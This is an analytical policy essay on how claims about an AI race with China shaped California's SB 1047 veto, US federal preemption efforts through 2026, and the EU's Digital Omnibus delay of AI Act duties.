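Wiener responded to the threat of departures by arguing that leaving California would not exempt developers from the bill. He told Lofgren that the duties came from "doing business in California", not from having an office there, so a developer could escape them only by giup the world's fifth-largest economy. He made the same point about OpenAI's letter on the day it arrived, in a press release reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the prediction of an exodus a "tired argument". He said technology companies had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and had stayed.

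Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed Wiener's reading. Its lawyers found nothing in the bill that limited it to developers who did business in California, and they argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The final text defined a developer by whether it trained a covered model and did not mention where the developer did business, so a court would probably have had to decide how far the bill reached. Wiener's reading was plausible, because California does regulate out-of-state companies that sell to its residents, but he stated it with more confidence than the text supported.

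If Wiener was right, a Chinese company with Californian customers would have faced the same duties as an American one, but a laboratory in Hangzhou that sold nothing in California would have escaped them. To answer concerns about competitors like that laboratory, Wiener needed to show that the bill would barely slow American developers. He came closest to showing this when he told Lofgren that the bill only required safety tests that the largest developers had already promised to perform.

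Wiener could also cite supporters with defence backgrounds. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, called the bill a "balanced legislative proposal". Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, also endorsed it. Both had worked on the kinds of danger the bill addressed, and their support made it harder to oppose the bill on national security grounds. However, neither endorsement measured the bill's effect on the race with China. Wiener overstated the case in saying that the testing requirements "can only strengthen our national security", because even a test that finds nothing takes time.

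Wiener had a stronger point when he replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". Kwon did object to state officials enforcing rules on weapons risks, but he did not say which of the bill's requirements would slow OpenAI down. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one.

### Anthropic's view of the amended bill

Anthropic, which builds frontier models and would have had to obey the bill, refused in July to support it without amendments. But it was "optimistic" that, with the changes it proposed, the bill would not "impede US competitiveness". Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what he had asked for. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but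 added, "we are not certain of this".

He said companies like his could probably manage the burden. He still worried about vague audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Silicon Republic nevertheless listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the next day.

Amodei did not mention China, although he had warned senators a year earlier that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. The two positions are consistent, because a pause would stop the work, while SB 1047 mostly required developers to write a safety policy, follow it and tell the truth about it. Anthropic already had such a policy, had applied it to two major product launches, and had found it "a reasonable burden". Few others offered first-hand evidence of the burden. However, Anthropic had designed its own policy and might gain if slower-moving competitors had to catch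 up, so its experience may understate the burden on other companies.

Anthropic also disagreed with the business groups about which parts of the bill would be harmful. NVCA and CalChamber objected to holding developers liable when someone else misused their models. Anthropic wanted to keep developers liable for a catastrophe if their weak precautions had contributed to it, but to reduce the state's power to intervene beforehand. It reasoned that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that developers would try harder to find them if they had to pay for disasters. Legislators therefore heard no agreed industry position on which duty would make America lose its lead.

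Anthropic accepted that federal rules might be best "in theory" for national security, but it thought serious misuse could be one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time.

### The veto

The legislature had received most of these letters when it voted. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate sent the bill to Governor Newsom the next day. Warnings about America's lead had evidently not persuaded most legislators. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House had already urged Newsom to veto the bill.

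Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. He objected mainly to the bill's thresholds, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

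Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller models is hard to reconcile with the China argument. Extending the bill to those models would have regulated more American companies, which someone worried about slowing American developers would want to avoid. His complaint about basic functions does support a lighter rule, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But he wrote of innovation as a public good and of California's 32 leading AI companies, and did not connect either to a race between countries.

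Newsom also rejected the argument that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, which OpenAI had linked to competition with China. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but had to be based on evidence and science.

Other arguments from the letters seem to have reached Newsom. CalChamber had said that the bill was wrong to equate a model's size with its risk. Lofgren had written in her first letter that she wanted rules to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same phrase appears in Newsom's message. The phrase is common, and he may not have taken it from her, but his demand for evidence closely matches hers. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) quoted her praising the veto on the ground that rules should rest on "empirical data". CalChamber (2024) was grateful for the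 veto because it thought the bill would have put California's place as the "global hub of innovation" at risk.

Newsom's veto message may not have given all his reasons. In a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter TheZvi had backed the bill, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader one. He suspected that Newsom vetoed it because of fear of harming the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition.

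Those doubts are reasonable, but they do not show that competition with China was the hidden reason for the veto. Concern about China could have been part of a general fear of harming the industry, and Newsom had a motive to leave it out. He wanted California to keep its role in AI safety, and citing a race between nations would have invited the reply that Washington should be in charge. On the other hand, warning about China was respectable in both parties and would have carried little political risk. His silence is therefore modest evidence that the argument did not decide the veto. Investors or members of Congress could still have made the case to him in private, with some effect.

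The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted leading experts to advise the state. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Their work preceded SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Newsom signed a year later.

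## How was it used to seek a ban on state AI laws?

In a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, more than five months after SB 1047 failed, OpenAI asked for protection from similar state laws. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that China had four strategic advantages in AI. First, the Chinese government could direct money, energy and talent as it chose. Second, it could press countries that wanted its infrastructure loans to adopt Chinese models. Third, Chinese laboratories could train on copyrighted work that might be off limits to American ones. Fourth, American states created "regulatory arbitrage" because their laws were, in his view, easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones.

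The phrase usually means moving a business to wherever the rules are lightest. Here, a Chinese company would gain without moving, because its American rivals had to obey laws that it could ignore. This was the asymmetry premise, and Lehane stated it more plainly than any of the letters against SB 1047 had.

He was probably right about enforcement, but unequal enforcement matters to the race only if the laws slow American developers. He was less definite about that, writing that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements that "may" hinder competitiveness. No state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier models, so he could not cite a delay caused by one. He was firmer about the size of the American lead, which he wrote was "not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was DeepSeek's R1, although he rated its reasoning as at best equal to that of several American models.

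Lehane proposed that companies could join a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government, which would test models and share intelligence about threats. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. The only such measure he named was SB 1047. He also wanted relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and from the uncertainty of "state-based liability regimes". In August 2024, OpenAI had asked for a clear federal framework to replace California's bill. Now it wanted to replace the state rules with a partnership that companies could decline to join.

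The submission acknowledged in a footnote that only an act of Congress could override state laws, an obstacle the White House faced nine months later.

### Who else raised China

The White House published 10,068 comments on its planned AI strategy. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted them with a language model and read 45 closely. They called preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, a "defining fault line" between industry and civil society. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms wanted preemption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw value in state legislatures' existing work on fairness.

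The study's totals cannot show how many people raised China. The study instructed a language model to treat "compete with China" as a sign of enthusiasm for fast development, and talk of a global AI race as a sign of concern for national security. A comment about China could therefore end up in either group, along with many comments that never mentioned it.

Carvão and colleagues quote companies on both national security and preemption. Microsoft cited threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia when it urged defence agencies to adopt American models. Meta said that restricting exports of open-weight models would help China. Anthropic wanted stronger export controls, and mandatory tests if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security. In arguing for federal preemption of state laws, though, companies complained mostly about cost and confusion. True Ventures,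 a venture capital firm, feared a "50-state AI regulatory morass". Andreessen Horowitz argued that Washington should regulate the market for models because it crosses state lines, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separately reviewed the 755 comments from organizations. Some shared the administration's focus on American leadership, others wanted stronger federal safeguards, and many asked for rules on high-risk uses. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright. Companies that wanted to override state laws submitted a small share of the comments, but they were also the ones whose frontier models would be regulated.

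### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except for general laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The moratorium was far broader than OpenAI's request for protection from state rules on frontier model security, because it would also have suspended laws on election deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, later wrote that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

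The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, a budget bill can contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states could keep federal broadband money only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. He argued that removing the ban would be a gift to China. In the final debate, he named China and Gavin Newsom among those who hated it.

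The list left out many Republicans who opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, and so had 17 Republican governors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it in the *New York Times*, though he sympathized with the worry about China. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and he wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

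Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium threatened her state's new law against cloning musicians' voices with AI. She and Cruz agreed on a shorter, five-year ban that exempted laws protecting children and artists, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. A day later she withdrew from the deal, saying that the wording could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not dispute that America was in a race, but she wanted federal protections in place before the states lost theirs.

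The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how unpopular it was, because its supporters could no longer win once Blackburn withdrew her support, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The House vote had also overstated support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a bill that was mainly about taxes and health spending.

Very few of the state laws that the Senate preserved could have slowed a frontier lab, which weakens the claim that keeping them helped China. Tennessee's law on voice cloning, for example, does not affect when a San Francisco company finishes training its next model. Cruz's argument was stronger for future laws. New York's legislature had passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, weeks before the vote, and a company planning several years ahead might reasonably have feared a dozen more. But a ban limited to frontier rules would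 have addressed that fear without suspending laws on deepfakes or hiring.

### The defence bill and the executive order

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, then told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding certain funds. IAPP pointed out that the plan was advisory, not legally binding, and that it was unclear whether it would affect any existing programme.

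In November Trump asked Congress to put preemption of state AI laws in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. He wrote on social media that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch us in the AI race". The argument seemed to suit a defence bill, but Republican leaders left the measure out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in". The article also cites a *Forbes* estimate of a $150 million lobbying fight between the two sides over state laws.

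The same defence bill lost a measure that would have made chip makers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China. On 8 December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws. A government that feared losing a few months of its lead because companies had to comply with state laws might have been expected to worry more about the chip sales.

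The order cited a race with adversaries. It could not repeal state laws, for the reason given in OpenAI's footnote, so it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

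The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law in March. In April the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump's order had singled out that law. Winning the lawsuit would do little to speed up frontier research.

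States kept adopting frontier AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Illinois followed with its own frontier law in 2026. The order may have discouraged legislators in states that depend more on federal money, but this effect is hard to measure because it would consist of bills that were never introduced.

### How big is the patchwork?

OpenAI's figure of 781 was a count of bills, and most bills fail. By the end of 2025, the year's total had passed 1,000. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that states adopted about 100 AI measures that year, roughly a tenth of those introduced.

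Most of the 100 laws had nothing to do with building models. North Dakota made it illegal to stalk people with an AI-powered robot. New York required its own agencies to publish details of their automated decision tools. The list also includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which makes regulation harder by restricting the government's power to limit people's use of computers. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 in 2025, of which about 20 became law.

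Very few of these laws specifically bind frontier developers, and none did when Lehane wrote. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three, from California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Three laws can still conflict, and a developer might find three slightly different duties more annoying than a single strict one. So far the differences look manageable. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours. If Larkspur, the fictional company, had to do all its transparency work three times, at $5 million each time, it would spend $15 million a year, or 0.25% of its revenue, and its model would still come out on 1 March.

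Some state laws also apply to smaller companies. California requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and it requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Either rule could be a nuisance for a small company. The patchwork of state laws is probably hardest on start-ups that sell AI for hiring, lending or health care in many states, because they have to check each state's rules on each use. That difficulty may justify a national law, but it has little to do with whether America or China has the best model.

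Congress's bill of June 2026 would have changed little for most of those start-ups. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the bill would not have affected general laws or rules on AI after deployment, including those on companion chatbots. The laws most at risk were rules for developers, including the three frontier laws. Many of the laws that people complain about as a patchwork would therefore have stayed in force.

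### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws in return for federal rules on large frontier developers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), these developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, undergo third-party audits and retain federally licensed verifiers. The federal centre in charge would be authorized to spend $100 million a year, up from its current $15 million.

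The draft would bar states from regulating the development of models for three years. Federal law would absorb the three frontier laws, and state attorneys general would help enforce it. States would keep their rules on the deployment and use of AI, and injured people could still bring product liability claims. The draft therefore offered little of the protection from state liability that OpenAI had asked for in 2025.

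Members of both parties again objected. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

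The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July, went some way towards that by limiting preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the same institute calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. ARI, which campaigns for AI safety rules and had fought the earlier attempts at preemption, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

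Senators Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar were considering tougher terms, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The terms would impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

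| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What developers would owe instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Voluntary cooperation |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and verifiers |
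| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Much the same, with emergency powers for the government |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, details unpublished | A duty of care, and a possible block on release |

In May 2025 Cruz asked Sam Altman how badly a "heavy handed prior approval" process would hurt America in the race. Sixteen months later, in the Senate talks, he was negotiating over a federal power to block the release of some models. That is milder than requiring a licence for every model, and the AI incidents of 2026 had given every senator a reason to reconsider. But a federal block could delay releases more than any of the three state laws could, so his willingness to discuss one suggests that he objected to state regulation at least as much as to delay.

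The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

### Polls and campaign money

Voters have mostly preferred safety rules to faster AI development when pollsters asked them to choose. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result.

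The question was about rules versus speed, however, and someone who accepts a slower pace might not accept a Chinese lead. A fair test of the China argument would include how many months a rule would shorten the US lead by, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The fund's leaders said that laws like his would give China a chance to win. Yet one of its advertising campaigns instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, because of the company's work for the immigration authorities. The fund apparently doubted that the China argument would persuade Democratic voters in Manhattan.

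In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes broad preemption of state laws. AI companies therefore funded both sides, though the side that wanted to override state laws had more of their money at the start.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, so Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship in January. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework, not necessarily from Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Republicans who want preemption now need Democratic votes even to get a bill out of committee, so they will probably have to offer stronger federal duties or accept weaker preemption.

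Some of the autumn proposals drop the trade and would let states keep stronger laws. On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline for an AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal minimum of this kind would not satisfy anyone whose main complaint is the patchwork of state laws, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

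Supporters of preemption still cite the race with China, but many now use it to argue for a single binding rule. Congressman Jay Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to his office. In March 2025, OpenAI had cited the same goal when it asked for a voluntary scheme.

Defenders of state laws tend to respond with other arguments, such as those about children, artists and states' rights. When safety groups do bring up China, they often talk about chips, and ask why a government so worried about its lead would sell them to China. None of the ten comments that Trahan's office published in praise of the FRONTIER Act mentions China by name, though one cites Kimi, a Chinese model, as an example of AI misbehaving.

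## How did competition with China figure in Europe's simplification of its AI rules?

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that covers frontier models, entered into force on 1 August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. European opponents were therefore trying to delay or cut existing rules. They could hardly warn of losing a lead over China, because Europe had none. In the terms used earlier, L is below zero for Europe, and a rule that slows its developers more than China's leaves them further behind. European politicians and companies therefore talked about catching up, and they usually named the United States before China.

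### What the AI Act requires

The Act has separate rules for models and for uses. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does not need approval before releasing it.

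These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkspur, the fictional company with revenue of $6 billion, the maximum would be $180 million.

The rules on high-risk uses cover many more companies. They apply to AI for purposes such as hiring, lending, education and policing, and to AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A provider must manage risks, check its training data, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Most providers of hiring or lending systems may assess their own compliance, while makers of some products need approval from an outside body. These rules come closer to licensing than the rules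 on models do, but they do not apply to a company that only builds frontier models.

The original law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), scheduled the duties on high-risk AI to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for regulated products.

Foreign companies must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, but a European start-up usually sells at home first, so it must comply earlier than a rival that started in Shenzhen or San Francisco.

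### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness on 9 September 2024 at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. He thought Europe needed to invest €750–800 billion a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of its output, to close the gap with the United States and China, according to HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*.

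In his foreword, Draghi asked Europe to close "the innovation gap with the US and China", but his figures on AI showed a much wider gap with America than with China. American developers had built about 70 per cent of the world's foundation models since 2017. American companies received 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and European ones 6 per cent, as Italy News reported.

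Draghi thought Europe had largely missed the digital revolution brought by the internet, and he blamed the technology sector for most of the productivity gap with the United States, in a passage quoted in Techzine's *European competitiveness under pressure due to overly strict and complex policies*. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) reports that he hoped AI would help Europe regain ground it had lost, again to the United States. He had more to say about China as a subsidized competitor in electric cars and clean technology, and as a supplier of critical minerals.

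Mario Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. He also criticized the AI Act for placing extra requirements on models above a threshold of computing power. Those requirements were eleven months from taking effect, so he could only predict what they would cost.

Others used Draghi's report to ask for much more. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, called for the EU to rescind the Act and start again with narrower rules. It cited Scale AI, an American data company that had chosen London over the EU for an office, and Meta's decision to withhold its latest model from Europe, which opponents of SB 1047 had also cited. Neither case shows a gain for China, because the investment went to Britain and the model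 was American.

### The liability directive

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive. People harmed by an AI system can find it hard to prove who was at fault, because the company holds the evidence. The directive would have let courts order AI companies to disclose that evidence, and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the company's fault had caused the harm, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* explains.

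The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. JD Vance had given his Paris speech the same day, and *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) connected the two events. The timing suggests a link, but the withdrawal was part of the Commission's annual work programme, which takes more than a day to prepare. The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, which also mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) seems to give the fairest account, which is that American opposition may have influenced the decision but the proposal already had poor prospects.

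Competitiveness clearly mattered too. The Commission dropped a long-delayed privacy law in the same programme, and von der Leyen promised in Paris to "cut red tape", as Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* notes. She mentioned China in that speech, but only to reject the idea that Europe was late and that "the US and China have already got ahead". Vance complained about the burden on American companies. The evidence therefore points to a stalled negotiation, a general wish to cut rules and perhaps some American pressure, with little sign that fear of China decided the matter.

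Axel Voss, the German conservative handling the directive in the European Parliament, wanted to keep it. He had said in 2024 that the EU's new product liability rules left enough "loopholes" to justify a separate law, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. After the announcement, he complained that only the largest technology companies would benefit. His complaint had some merit on competitiveness, because a small company selling across Europe now has to understand up to 27 national versions of fault-based liability and is less able than a large one to afford the lawyers.

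In March 2025 a Commission official told the Parliament that a final decision on whether to scrap the proposed AI liability rules would come by August, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025). The Commission withdrew the proposal later that year. However, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for certain harms from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

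### The action plan and the company letters

According to the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, Europe had less data-centre capacity than either the United States or China. The plan's main remedy was public and private investment in computing power, including "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. On the AI Act, the Commission mostly offered companies help with compliance and asked them where they were having difficulty.

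In an open letter of September 2024, Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and others warned that unclear rules, mainly on using data to train models, would deprive Europeans of advances enjoyed in "the US, China and India". The signatories named China as one of three places that would get the technology first, and did not suggest that it would dominate the other two. Meta, as an American company, had little reason to fear a US lead.

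The best-known letter came on 3 July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect within a month. The letter argued that complex, overlapping rules threatened European AI developers and the ability of other industries to use AI at the scale required by "global competition", a phrase that applies to the United States at least as much as to China. Most of the signatories used AI rather than developed it, and a manufacturer's worry about buying and installing AI systems is different from a fear of falling behind in frontier development.

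Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, thought a pause would not go far enough and wanted Europe to rewrite its rules, especially those on data. The Commission refused the pause. Its spokesman said the next day that there would be "no stop the clock", and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

Mistral then agreed to follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice for meeting those duties, a week after its chief executive had asked for a delay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, while Meta refused. A company can obey a rule it thinks unwise, so the signatures do not prove that the duties are easy to meet, but they make it harder to believe that the duties were unworkable for a developer of Mistral's size.

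In September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks better. He thought the earlier rules had caused no major complications and the code of practice had made developers' responsibilities clearer. He said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three, figures that also appear in Particle News' *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind*. This time China was well ahead of Europe too. But the rules Draghi wanted to delay cover uses of AI in fields such as health and infrastructure, and they have little effect on how many large models Europe trains.

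### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), an omnibus being a bill that amends several laws at once. The bill was part of the Commission's programme to simplify EU rules. The Commission wrote that it wanted to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and make the EU "a global leader in AI". It named neither China nor the United States in its reasons for the proposal.

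The Commission argued for delaying the high-risk duties on practical grounds. Those duties depend on technical standards, which tell a company what counts as, for example, adequate human oversight. The standards were late, and many member states had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. The Commission feared that companies would spend more and innovate more slowly if the duties began before it was clear how to meet them. This is a version of the slowdown premise, but it rests on Europe's own late preparations and does not depend on competition with China.

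The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.06 per cent of the investment that Draghi thought Europe needed each year. The Commission left out benefits it could not quantify, such as products reaching the market sooner. It considered the amendments technical, so it did not carry out a full impact assessment. It also did not estimate how far they would narrow the gap with any competitor.

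The Parliament and the governments of the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. They wanted to adopt it before the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. That deadline gave even members of the Parliament who liked the original law a reason to vote for a delay, since the duties would otherwise have applied before there were standards for meeting them. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July and does not mention China.

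| Duty | Original start | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaching the duties on those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
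| Training staff to understand AI | 2 February 2025 | Still in force, but weaker |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment did not change the substance of the duties on general-purpose models. The only closely related change is that the Commission can no longer make the code of practice a generally valid rule by formally approving it. The companies that wrote in July 2025 therefore won a delay for high-risk systems but little for frontier models. The surviving duties broadly resemble those in California's SB 53.

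An independent website's guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is nearly right to claim that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The exception is the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025 and required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding, and do not have to guarantee any particular level.

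The legislators also cut less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when standards were ready, but the legislators set fixed dates. It wanted to shift the training duty from companies to governments and itself, but they kept a weaker duty on companies. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to register certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but the final law shortens the registration form instead.

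Other changes strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. It can inspect company premises, demand explanations and impose fines. If a company defies an order, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. A frontier developer may still prefer this to dealing with 27 national authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the new law as a broad pause.

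### Objections to the competitiveness case

Socialist, liberal and Green members of the Parliament had complained about the Commission's plans when drafts leaked in November 2025. A group of 127 civil society organizations and trade unions called the plans "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were objecting to the whole digital package, including changes to data protection law, and the description fits the AI part less well. Still, because of the delay, someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will have to do without most of the Act's high-risk protections, even if the delay makes Europe more competitive.

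Several economists and lawyers doubted that regulation was the main cause of Europe's weakness. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2024 that Europe's technology companies suffered more from shallow capital markets, a fragmented single market, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. Draghi also gave much of his attention to causes other than regulation. In 2025 he pointed out that natural gas cost nearly four times as much in Europe as in America, a significant difference for data centre operators.

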